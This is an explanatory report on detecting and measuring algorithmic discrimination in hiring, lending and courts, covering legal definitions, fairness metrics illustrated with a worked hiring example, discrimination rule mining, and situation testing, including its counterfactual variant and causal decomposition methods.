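# Detecting and removing algorithmic discrimination, and the case for studying its foundations first

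## Algorithmic discrimination, its measures and the two strands of research

Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination that results from the decisions of computer programs. Employers use programs to sort job applications, banks to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such a program discriminates when it gives people worse outcomes because of a characteristic like sex or race. It also discriminates when it applies a seemingly neutral rule that puts people who share such a characteristic at an unjustified disadvantage.

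A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids basing unfavourable treatment. These attributes vary between legal systems. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists the main grounds in European Union directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. Researchers compare the protected group, the people who may have been disadvantaged, with a favoured group, such as women with men or immigrants with natives.

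"Discriminate" once meant only "distinguish", which a program that sorts applicants must do to be useful. In its negative sense, as Žliobaitė notes, discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a group rather than on their own merits. It also requires that some outcomes be better than others. A lender can discriminate in setting interest rates because a loan at 3% is better than one at 5%, but sorting people into categories is not discrimination if no category is better than another.

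Algorithmic discrimination is older than the research on it. Berendt (2020), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, describes a London medical school that screened applicants with a program whose rules came from the school's earlier admissions decisions. In 1988 Lowry and Macpherson reported that the program systematically discriminated against women and against people with non-European-sounding names.

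### How a model comes to disadvantage a group

Most of the programs in question today are models that a learning algorithm has built from records of earlier cases, called the training data. The algorithm is a general procedure for finding patterns, and the model is the resulting decision rule, which an employer or a bank then applies to new people. Žliobaitė argues that only the model can discriminate, because the algorithm makes no decisions about anyone.

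Suppose a firm trains an algorithm on its files on past applicants, which record their schooling, experience and test results, and whether a manager hired them. The algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the managers' decisions from the other information with as few errors as possible. If the managers held women to a higher standard, a rule that does the same will match the files better than one that does not. The algorithm can therefore learn to discriminate against women even if nobody running it wishes them harm and its calculations are correct.

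Deleting the column that records sex does not stop a model from discriminating against women if other columns carry the same information. A long career break or part-time work may indicate a woman often enough for the algorithm to give it a negative weight, and the model then scores women lower without any record of who is a woman. A permitted attribute that carries information about the protected one is called a proxy. Older papers call it a redlining attribute, after an American practice that began in the 1930s. Surveyors marked certain neighbourhoods in red on city maps as poor risks for property lending, and residents paid more for loans or could not get them. Berendt writes that the red areas were predominantly black. A lender could therefore treat black and white residents of the same street alike and still do black borrowers most of the harm that direct discrimination would.

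Records can also mislead by what they leave out. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that hiring tools rest on data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers, and can therefore shut out qualified people by race, sex, ethnicity or disability. Burrows formerly chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. If nine in ten files belong to men, for example, the rule with the fewest errors overall is roughly the rule that fits men, and even many errors about women add little to the total.

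Discrimination is harder to address when the records are accurate and complete. In a country where women earn less than men, a model that classes women as lower earners is correct. Berendt says such a model describes a biased world, and that the bias arises when somebody uses its output to propose salaries. The description then becomes a recommendation to keep paying women less. Cleaning the data would not help, because the data contain no errors.

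Human decision-makers have all these failings too. But people decide case by case. A prejudiced manager's bias varies from day to day, and other managers in the same trade may decide differently. A model applies the same rule to everyone it assesses. Žliobaitė concludes that models may discriminate more systematically than people do, and on a larger scale.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

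European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse, because of a protected attribute, than someone else is or would be treated in a comparable situation, as when a landlord refuses tenants from a racial minority. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule, criterion or practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity. The rule does not mention disability, but it excludes people whose sight is too impaired for them to hold a licence.

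The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Berendt regards disparate impact as close enough to indirect discrimination for the study of algorithms, and this report uses the same pairing, though it is not exact. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, which can include the use of a proxy, and disparate impact as disproportionate harm that needs no proof of intent. They argue that machine learning research oversimplifies both ideas, because many papers treat any use of the protected attribute as disparate treatment and any unequal outcome as disparate impact, whereas a court considers the context and reasons.

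Žliobaitė turns the two legal ideas into two conditions on a model. Write ŷ for the model's output, S for a person's protected attributes and X for everything else in the file. The first condition rules out direct discrimination:

E(ŷ | X, S) = E(ŷ | X)

In words: once X is known, learning a person's sex or race should make no difference to the output that one expects. The condition amounts to a twin test. Two applicants who are alike in everything except the protected attribute should get the same prediction. Redlining passes the twin test, since black and white neighbours get the same refusal, so Žliobaitė needs a second condition. Where X and S are related, the output may vary with X only as far as someone can justify:

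E(ŷ | X) = e*(ŷ | X)

Most of the difficulty lies in e*, the justified relation between the permitted attributes and the outcome. Žliobaitė says that finding and defending it is very challenging.

Part of the answer depends on explanatory attributes, the characteristics that people accept as legitimate reasons for different outcomes. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses pay as an example. A comparison of women's and men's pay should match people by profession and position, because even two groups of men, such as chief executives and kitchen hands, can have an enormous pay gap that has nothing to do with sex. But the same attribute can be both a legitimate reason and a proxy for group membership. Education may explain why a bank or an employer accepts natives more often than immigrants, but it may also indicate who is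 an immigrant, and no statistic can settle whether it should count as a reason or a proxy.

### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have a rough numerical test for disparate impact in hiring, from guidelines they adopted in 1978. They generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires half of its white applicants, for example, a rate below 40% for black applicants would generally count as such evidence.

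Under the guidelines, the rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are so small that chance could explain it, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants untypical.

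When a procedure has an adverse impact, the agencies treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that test scores correlate with important elements of job performance. If two procedures would serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Burrows sees the central question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and thinks it applies as well to a program that scores résumés as it did to the tests of the 1960s.

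The rule thus gives a reason to investigate. Žliobaitė overstates it by presenting it as the threshold below which US courts deem decisions discriminatory. Chien and colleagues point out that the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and they find that machine learning papers give it far more weight than its modest place in the law deserves. Its official standing is also in doubt, since the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers will continue to use the calculation even if the guidelines are rescinded.

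### A hiring example

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a firm. Thirty of the women are qualified, and the firm hires 20 women, 15 of them qualified. Fifty of the men are qualified, and the firm hires 40 men, 35 of them qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, hired | 15 | 35 |
| Qualified, rejected | 15 | 15 |
| Unqualified, hired | 5 | 5 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 65 | 45 |
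| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision. Here it is 0.20 for women and 0.40 for men. The simplest measures of discrimination compare these two rates and ignore everything else about the applicants.

- The mean difference is the favoured group's acceptance rate minus the protected group's: 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.
- The impact ratio is the protected group's acceptance rate divided by the favoured group's: 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.
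- The odds ratio compares the odds of acceptance, that is, acceptances per rejection. A man's odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and a woman's are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the ratio is 2.67.

Equal treatment gives a mean difference of 0 and ratios of 1. A disadvantage to women puts the impact ratio below 1 and the odds ratio above 1, because the men's figure is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second. Sign conventions and names vary between papers. Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which would give −0.20 for this firm, and the mean difference is also called the discrimination score, risk difference or selection lift. The odds ratio is popular because the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, convert directly into odds ratios. The normalised difference divides the mean difference by the largest value it could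 take at the same overall acceptance rate.

The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio, and the firm's ratio of 0.50 is well below the required 0.80. With 40 men hired, the firm would have to hire 32 women to meet the rule. A standard test of whether the gap could be due to chance divides the mean difference by its standard error, which here is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or about 0.063. The result is 3.16. If the firm treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction less than twice in a thousand times. If the firm instead had ten applicants of each sex and hired four men and two women, the impact ratio would still be 0.50, but the test would give 1.0, and chance alone would produce such a gap about a third of the time. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticizes audits in general on these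 grounds, arguing that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

None of these comparisons accounts for who was qualified. In prediction terms, the true outcome is whether an applicant is qualified, and a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. The base rate is 0.30 for the women and 0.50 for the men. If we treat each hire as a prediction that the applicant is qualified, we can make another set of comparisons.

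| Measure | What it divides | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Qualified people hired, by all qualified people | 15/30 = 0.50 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | Unqualified people hired, by all unqualified people | 5/70 = 0.07 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Qualified people hired, by all people hired | 15/20 = 0.75 | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions, by all applicants | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |

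The firm is equally accurate for women and men, judging 80 of each correctly. It also makes the same number of each kind of mistake, rejecting 15 qualified people and hiring five unqualified people of each sex. But fewer of the women are qualified, so those 15 rejections mean that the firm hires only 50% of qualified women, compared with 70% of qualified men. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it also counts the unqualified applicants the firm correctly rejects, and more of those are women.

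The true-positive rate matters to good candidates who want a fair chance. Precision matters more to the employer, who wants to know how reliably a job offer indicates a good candidate. The firm's precision is lower for women than for men, so someone who looked only at this measure might think the firm had been too generous to women.

Researchers have made a criterion of fairness out of most of these comparisons:

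- Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. The firm fails it, at 0.20 against 0.40.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates. The firm fails it, at 0.50 against 0.70.
- Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. The firm fails on both counts, though the false-positive rates are close.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision. The firm fails it, at 0.75 against 0.875.

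Ferrara states the criteria in terms of statistical independence, which makes their similarities easier to see. Under statistical parity, the decision is independent of the protected attribute. Under equalised odds, it is independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. Under the third condition, the true outcome is independent of the protected attribute among people who get the same decision. This is a little stricter than predictive parity because it covers the rejected as well as the hired. Of the 80 women the firm rejected, 15 were qualified (0.19), as were 15 of the 60 men it rejected (0.25).

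Even a firm that makes no hiring errors can meet some fairness criteria and fail others. If a firm hires all 30 qualified women, all 50 qualified men and nobody else, its true-positive rates and precision are 1 for both sexes, and its false-positive rates are 0. It therefore fully meets equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. But its acceptance rates are 0.30 for women and 0.50 for men. The mean difference is 0.20, the same as for the firm that turned away half of the qualified women, and the impact ratio is 0.60, which still fails the four-fifths rule. One cannot reliably distinguish the two firms by their acceptance rates alone. A defender of statistical parity could reply by asking why only 30 of the women count as qualified.

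The reply has force because an assessor decided who was recorded as qualified. Suppose that prejudiced assessors wrongly marked 20 of the rejected women as unqualified. The true number of qualified women is then 50, the same as for the men, and the true-positive rate for women drops from 0.50 to 15/50, or 0.30. The mean difference stays at 0.20 because it doesn't use the label. Žliobaitė gives a similar warning about a measure that compares a model's average errors in each group. A model that reproduces discriminatory records perfectly has no errors, so this measure detects no discrimination. Measures that rely on the true outcome therefore depend on how accurately it was recorded, while measures that ignore it count every difference in qualification as discrimination. Avoiding both faults seems to require some knowledge of how the records were made.

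### Detection and removal

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by whether it came from society, came from technical constraints, or emerged only in use. Formal study began in 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini introduced discrimination-aware data mining. Data mining is the automatic search for patterns in large collections of records. According to Berendt, they set two tasks: to discover whether a set of patterns gave evidence of discrimination in the data, and to prevent discrimination when somebody used those patterns to make predictions. American researchers took up similar questions a few years later under the name "fairness".

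The two tasks became two strands of research, which Liu and colleagues call detection and removal. In June 2026, Ferrara still reviewed the detection and mitigation of unfairness under separate headings.

Detection methods examine records of past decisions or the output of a model in use. One approach searches the records for if-then rules, such as "if the applicant lives in this district, refuse the loan", and assesses each rule for possible discrimination. In an older approach from statistics, the analyst fits an equation that predicts the decision from the protected attribute and other characteristics, then checks whether the protected attribute still has a significant weight.

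Removal means producing a model that does not discriminate, and researchers have tried to intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by altering some of the recorded decisions, and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. In-processing changes the training procedure so that the algorithm looks for an accurate rule that keeps discrimination within a limit. Post-processing adjusts the trained model or its decisions.

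Both strands, detection and removal, depend on a measure. An auditor cannot conclude anything from a table of hires without a figure and some idea of how large a figure is too large. Removal also needs a measure because a computer can optimise only a quantity that somebody has specified, not fairness in general. In 2008, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini used one chosen metric for both tasks. They flagged a pattern when its score on that metric passed a threshold, and prevented discrimination by dropping the flagged patterns.

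In the hiring example, both the auditor's conclusion and the remedy depend on the choice of measure. An auditor who compares accuracy will clear the firm, but one who computes the impact ratio will want an explanation. The table below shows one way of changing the female hires to meet each criterion, with the 40 male hires left unchanged.

| Criterion to meet | Women hired | Of them qualified | Acceptance rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
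|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the firm as it is) | 20 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Statistical parity | 40 | 30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 26 | 21 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Equalised odds | 28 | 21 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Predictive parity | 16 | 14 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.875 |
| The men, for comparison | 40 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |

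The remedies range from hiring 20 more women to hiring four fewer. Under statistical parity, every qualified woman gets a job, while 15 qualified men still do not. Equalised odds makes the women's error rates equal to the men's but leaves an impact ratio of 0.70, so a firm that met this standard would still fall below the four-fifths threshold. Under predictive parity, a job offer must be as reliable a sign of quality for a woman as for a man. The firm can achieve this by making fewer offers to women, and nothing would prevent a program that optimised only for equal precision from choosing this solution. Each measure can be satisfied in other ways, and a sensible designer would add further conditions, but must first know that they are needed.

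Similar disagreements have arisen over tools used by courts. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Others disputed that the figures showed unfairness. Part of the dispute is mathematical. As Ferrara recounts, when base rates differ between groups, a program cannot satisfy both equalised odds and the stricter form of predictive parity, except in special cases.

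The mean difference in recorded outcomes is the data score, and the mean difference in a model's predictions is the model score. In the example, 0.20 is a data score if managers made the 60 hires and a model score if a screening model made them. The two scores can differ for the same applicants, so a firm cannot check its model by checking only its records.

Either way, someone must know who belongs to which group. A firm that refuses to record sex or race cannot compute any of the figures above, and an algorithm cannot keep them within bounds without this information. Žliobaitė proposes a compromise in which the learning algorithm may use the protected attribute during training to control the disparity, but the finished model may not use it when deciding about a person. A model trained without the attribute may turn out not to discriminate, but only by chance.

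By 2015 there were many methods but no agreement on how to judge them. Žliobaitė observed that papers often proposed a new measure of discrimination together with a new algorithm to optimise it, which made it difficult to compare methods or recommend one. Žliobaitė and, three years later, Liu and colleagues studied the foundations instead, because they believed researchers should understand how the measures behave and how models come to discriminate before building more interventions. Otherwise, a method may do well on the measure its inventors chose but leave the protected group no better off.

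## Finding discrimination in records of past decisions

Detection starts from a file of past decisions, with one row per person that records the outcome, the person's protected attributes and some of what the decision-maker knew. One method uses this file to judge the decisions as a whole. Others list situations in which a group did badly, measure the gap that legitimate reasons leave unexplained, or identify individuals who may have grounds for complaint. All of these results are only preliminary evidence, because the decision-maker may still be able to justify the criterion that led to the disparity.

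### Significance tests

The oldest methods come from statistics and test whether chance could explain a gap. In the hiring example, the mean difference is about 3.2 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes the newer methods as building on these statistical ones.

With the same acceptance rates but only 20 applicants of each sex, the figure falls to 1.41. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six, so the gap is not significant by the usual standard of one in twenty. The firm would need about 39 applicants of each sex for it to be significant.

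A small employer can treat applicants exactly as a large one does and pass a significance test that the large one fails. Žliobaitė warns that a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no discrimination, since the sample may be too small. With a large sample, even a tiny gap can be significant. If a bank accepts 40% of 500,000 men and 39.8% of 500,000 women, the test statistic is about 2.0, which is significant, although the impact ratio is 0.995.

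For salaries or interest rates, a variant of the test compares group averages. If a few extreme values would distort the averages, the analyst ranks everyone and compares the groups' ranks instead. Another variant, the chi-square test, compares many ethnic groups at once, but a significant result shows only that at least one group differs, not which one.

To account for other characteristics, the analyst can fit a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome from sex and, say, experience and test scores. If sex is the only predictor, its weight is the difference between the average outcomes for women and men. With experience and scores included, the weight estimates the gap between women and men who have the same experience and scores. This estimate depends on which variables the equation includes. If managers also considered references that the file omits, the weight on sex also reflects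 any difference between women's and men's references. If the file includes ratings by a prejudiced supervisor, adding them to the equation hides part of the discrimination.

### Searching for discriminatory rules

A test of the whole file can also miss discrimination that affects only some of the people in it. A bank might accept women as often as men overall and still make it very hard for older women to get car loans. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) introduced a way to search for such cases automatically. The program goes through the combinations of characteristics that occur often enough in the file and turns each into an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has a degree, reject". The confidence of a rule is the share of people meeting its condition who got the outcome it states. A rule is suspicious if its confidence rises sharply when the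 program adds a protected attribute to the condition.

Suppose the files in the hiring example also record who has a degree.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a degree | 40 | 60 |
| Of them hired | 14 (0.35) | 36 (0.60) |
| Applicants without a degree | 60 | 40 |
| Of them hired | 6 (0.10) | 4 (0.10) |

The firm rejected 50 of the 100 applicants with a degree, so the rule "degree → reject" has a confidence of 0.50. It rejected 26 of the 40 women with a degree, so the rule "degree and woman → reject" has a confidence of 0.65. The extended lift is the second figure divided by the first. For a context B, a protected characteristic A and an outcome C:

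extended lift = confidence(A and B → C) / confidence(B → C)

Here the lift is 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.30. Among applicants without a degree, the firm rejected 90% of everyone and 90% of the women, so the lift is 1. The firm therefore treats women and men without degrees alike, and the problem is among applicants with degrees, where it rejects women more often than men.

An analyst chooses a threshold and calls every rule whose lift reaches it discriminatory. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the full-length version of the 2008 work, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give the example of a lender that puts 25% of New Yorkers in its bad credit class but 75% of black New Yorkers. The lift is the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is 3. The comparison is with everyone in the context, including the protected group, so if almost everyone in the context is black, the lift stays close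 to 1 however well the few white applicants do.

The lift also depends on which outcome the analyst examines. Ruggieri and colleagues ran their program on a public file of 1,000 German bank customers. Among customers who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% had a good credit rating, compared with 84.6% of the married, divorced or separated women among them. The lift for a good rating is 0.88, which looks like a small disadvantage. For a bad rating, the figures are 3.7% and 15.4%, and the lift is 4.15. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure that uses the larger of the two lifts. But the 15.4% is two women out of 13, so one more or one fewer bad rating would have changed the result a great deal.

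Small numbers are a general problem for this method, because the most extreme lifts tend to come from the smallest groups. One rule in the German file, with a lift of 9, concerns 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. Two of them had a bad rating, and those two were the only ones older than about 52. The program also produces far more rules than anyone can read. Even when limited to combinations found in at least 1% of the records, it generated 1.45 million rules that mentioned a protected characteristic. Lowering the threshold to 0.3% raised the number to 20 million.

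Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, added significance tests to the rules. These help in judging a single rule, but with 1.45 million rules, a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate could flag about 72,000 even if the bank had treated everyone alike. The same three researchers point out in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* that in practice analysts rank the rules and investigate only the top few, because they have limited time and money. The choice of ranking measure therefore affects which people's cases are investigated.

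Rule mining can also detect redlining in files that don't record race, if the analyst has the right outside information. Suppose a lender puts 95% of the residents of one New York neighbourhood in the bad credit class, and the census shows that 80% of the residents are black. Even if the five in every 100 residents who avoid a bad rating are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents still have one, or 93.75%. That is at least 3.75 times the city's average rate of 25%. This shows that the lender's treatment of the neighbourhood fell mostly on black people, but not that their white neighbours fared better.

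The calculation needs accurate outside information. Ruggieri and colleagues tested the calculation by hiding the protected characteristics in the German file and using age under about 30 as a stand-in for being a woman who was not single. In one group of customers, 95% of the young people were such women. From this and one other figure, they inferred a lift of at least 3.19, close to the true value of 3.37. If they had known only that the share was at least 90%, the guaranteed minimum would have dropped to 1.93.

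### Allowing for legitimate reasons

Rule mining showed that the firm treated applicants with and without degrees differently, but not how much of the overall gap of 0.20 is due to degrees. Sixty of the men have a degree, compared with 40 of the women. If a degree is an acceptable reason to prefer an applicant (who gets to decide this is a separate question), part of the gap is legitimate. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders worked out a formula for the remainder, which Žliobaitė sets out in the survey. The unexplained difference is the mean difference d minus an explained part:

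unexplained difference = d − Σ p*(z) × [share of men with z − share of women with z]

The sum covers every value z of the explanatory attribute, here having or not having a degree. The term p*(z) is the acceptance rate that people with that value should have had. Nobody can observe this rate, so the three researchers recommend using the average of the two groups' actual rates. For applicants with a degree, the average is (0.60 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.475, and for those without one it is 0.10. The explained part of the gap is 0.475 × (0.60 − 0.40) + 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.075. The unexplained part is 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125, so degrees account for a little over a third of the gap.

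The choice of p* affects the answer. If men's rates are the proper standard, because the firm treated men correctly and women too harshly, the unexplained difference is 0.10. If women's rates are the standard, it is 0.15. Using the average of the two rates gives 0.125, a compromise between these two views of what the firm would have done without discrimination. Because 0.125 is an overall figure, it does not show that the firm discriminated only among applicants with degrees.

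With several explanatory attributes, the analyst soon runs out of people to compare. Ten attributes with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most of them would contain nobody. Kamiran and colleagues grouped similar people into clusters and treated each cluster as one value of z. Calders and colleagues (2013) used propensity scores, which are common in clinical trials as estimates of a patient's chance of receiving a treatment. They trained a model to estimate each person's chance of belonging to the protected group from the permitted attributes. They then divided people into five bands by this score and measured discrimination within each band. If the protected group is women, the men and women in a band have attributes about equally typical of women, so comparing them is fairer than comparing all men with all women.

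Propensity scores are unreliable if the permitted attributes predict sex too well. The top band is then almost entirely female and the bottom band almost entirely male, so neither has enough people of the other sex for a comparison. The method also treats every attribute in the model as a legitimate reason, so it can miss discrimination that operates through a proxy such as part-time work. Mancuhan and Clifton (2014) took nearly the opposite approach with the belift ratio, which does not let any attribute related to the protected one explain a difference. Žliobaitė objects that if more women apply to a university's most competitive programme, this measure counts the whole resulting gap as discrimination. All of these measures are less reliable for small groups, and a gap can even change direction when an analyst combines groups, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

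### Situation testing

A court usually has to decide whether a particular person suffered discrimination, and a figure for the whole firm doesn't settle that. In the legal procedure of situation testing, investigators compare how a decision-maker treats two people who are alike except for a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini showed in 2011 how to make a similar comparison from records.

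For a rejected woman, the program finds the k women and the k men in the file most similar to her. It measures similarity by a distance that leaves out sex and the decision. For a number such as salary, the distance is the difference between two people's values divided by the range in the file. For a category such as profession, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The program averages these distances over all the attributes to get the overall distance. It then compares the rejection rates of the k women and the k men.

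Suppose k is 15, and the firm rejected 12 of the 15 most similar women but only six of the 15 most similar men. The rejection rates are 0.80 and 0.40, a difference of 0.40. The standard error of the difference is 0.163, so its one-sided 95% confidence interval starts at 0.13. Since this is above zero, the difference is statistically significant and supports the woman's case. The analyst can repeat the comparison for every rejected woman to estimate the share the firm discriminated against.

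The choice of distance matters because the simple average gives a trivial attribute as much weight as an important one. To address this, Lenders and Calders proposed an algorithm that learns the weights from data, according to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024). The analyst must also choose k, the number of neighbours. With few neighbours the comparison is noisy, and with many it includes people who aren't very similar.

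It also matters which groups the neighbours come from. Zemel and colleagues (2013) proposed a related measure, consistency, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours from any group. Žliobaitė shows that it fails to detect redlining. Suppose all the black applicants live in one district and all the white applicants in another, and the bank refuses everyone in the first and accepts everyone in the second. Each person gets the same decision as their neighbours, so consistency is perfect. Situation testing would flag the black applicants, because it compares them with white applicants, who all live in the other district. But if the analyst limits how far away a neighbour can be, there may be nobody to compare them with.

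### Changing what sex would have changed

Situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same salary and savings. If women earn less because of past discrimination, this may be the wrong comparison, since a woman who earned $35,000 might have earned more as a man. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) therefore compares her with men whose salary and savings resemble what she would have had as a man.

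To describe this man, they need a structural causal model, a set of equations for how sex influences each of the other attributes. They first use the woman's record to work out the part of her salary and savings that the equations don't attribute to sex. Then they change her sex to male in the equations and recalculate the other attributes. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and savings of $7,048 becomes a man with $50,796 and $13,852. The program still compares her with the most similar women, but it now looks for the men most similar to this imaginary man.

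Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both versions on simulated loan applications from 1,712 women and about 3,300 men. In the simulation, the bank considered only salary and balance, and women earned about $15,000 less than men on average. They also used the real grades and test scores of 21,790 law school applicants, with an admission rule of their own that accepted about 2%. Using 15 neighbours in each group, they found the following numbers of possible cases, with the statistically significant ones in brackets:

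| People tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Women applying for loans | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Non-white law school applicants | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Women applying to law school | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |

The extra loan cases came from changing which men each woman was compared with. For the women whom only the counterfactual version flagged, the bank had rejected 92% of similar women and 99% of men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing found nothing wrong. But the bank had rejected only 5% of the men who resembled the women's imaginary male versions. For women applying to law school, the counterfactual version found almost the same total number of cases, but fewer significant ones.

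There is no independent list of the people who suffered discrimination, so a higher count is not evidence of greater accuracy. The simulated bank never saw anyone's sex, and it treated women and men with the same finances alike. The extra cases are discrimination only if the bank should not have relied so heavily on salary and savings, which already reflected women's disadvantage. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that looking for indirect discrimination in this way can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the bank might justify its criteria in court, but they think the result is a reason to demand that justification.

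They also tested for discrimination against non-white women. When they tested for race and sex discrimination separately and counted only the people flagged in both tests, they found eight cases. When they treated non-white women as a single group and compared them with everyone else, they found 130. They take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise discrimination against a combination of characteristics, which they say EU law does not do. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because race seems to account for most of the additional cases. For these women, the comparison by race showed rejection rates of 93% and 23%, while the comparison by sex showed 96% and 94%, so many of them could probably have complained of race discrimination alone.

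### Separating the causal paths

The equations behind the imaginary man can also divide a gap between groups into its causes. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, express the mean difference as a sum:

mean difference = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The direct effect is how much the outcome would change if the decision-maker treated a person as a member of the other group and everything else stayed the same. The indirect effect passes through something that group membership influences, such as a degree or a proxy like a career break. The spurious effect comes from a common cause. For example, where people grew up can influence both their religion and their chances of getting a job.

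If we assume that nothing else influences both sex and hiring, or both degrees and hiring, we can calculate the effects from the hiring table. If women had degrees as often as men and the firm kept its present hiring rates for women, it would hire 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.25 of them. The rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is the indirect effect through degrees, 0.05. The remaining gap between 0.25 and the men's 0.40 is the direct effect, 0.15. If we instead start from the men and give them women's degree rate, both effects are 0.10. The two direct effects match the unexplained differences calculated with women's and men's hiring rates as the standard, and their average is the 0.125 that the formula gave. Conditional measures are therefore already causal estimates if the assumptions hold.

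The division also shows why an equal outcome can be misleading. Suppose every woman has a degree and only half the men do, while the firm keeps the hiring rates in the table. It then hires 35% of each sex, and the mean difference is zero. The women's better education exactly offsets the firm's harsher treatment of them. As Shingaki and Kuroki point out, a total of zero does not mean that each effect is zero.

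The assumptions are demanding. The records must include everything that influences both the protected attribute and the outcome, and everything that influences both the outcome and an intermediate attribute on the indirect path, such as a degree. If ambition makes people more likely both to get a degree and to impress an interviewer, and no column measures ambition, the calculation overstates the degree's effect. Alvarez and Ruggieri say such hidden causes are difficult to test for and to correct. Because different sets of equations may also fit the same records, they propose that the people involved in a dispute agree on the equations, which makes the result depend on that agreement.

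### Can sex or race change while all else stays the same?

Some scholars object to the comparison itself. An American appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Issa Kohler-Hausmann and others argue that this misunderstands race. In their view, race has influenced where a person lives, went to school and works, and how others respond to them, so one cannot change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same.

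The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses a well-known experiment in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes and followed a script, but black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The researchers did not standardize the testers' accents. One could say that accent is another difference they should have removed, or that it is part of what being black or white means to a car dealer. The same question applies to clothes and manner. Removing all such differences leaves a narrow idea of race and probably underestimates discrimination.

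Counterfactual situation testing lets salary and savings change along with sex, which addresses the complaint that everything else cannot stay the same. But the analyst must then say what would have changed and by how much, and the method doesn't satisfy critics who think no equation can describe the same person with a different race.

A more modest reply is to change the decision procedure rather than the people. An editor could hide the authors' names from reviewers on randomly chosen papers and see whether women's papers do better without them. The editor would then use sex only to group the results, and nobody would have to imagine a woman as a man. Records can sometimes provide a similar comparison without an experiment. If several journals began hiding names in different years, and the share of papers by women rose after each change but not at other journals, the names probably mattered.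 An analyst would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a new editor who hid the names and also encouraged more women to submit. Using records this way also requires a change in procedure, and most files of past decisions do not record one.

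## Testing systems that are in use

An analyst who works from past records can study only the cases in them, but someone with access to a running system may be able to choose the cases and so see how it responds to people who differ in only one respect.

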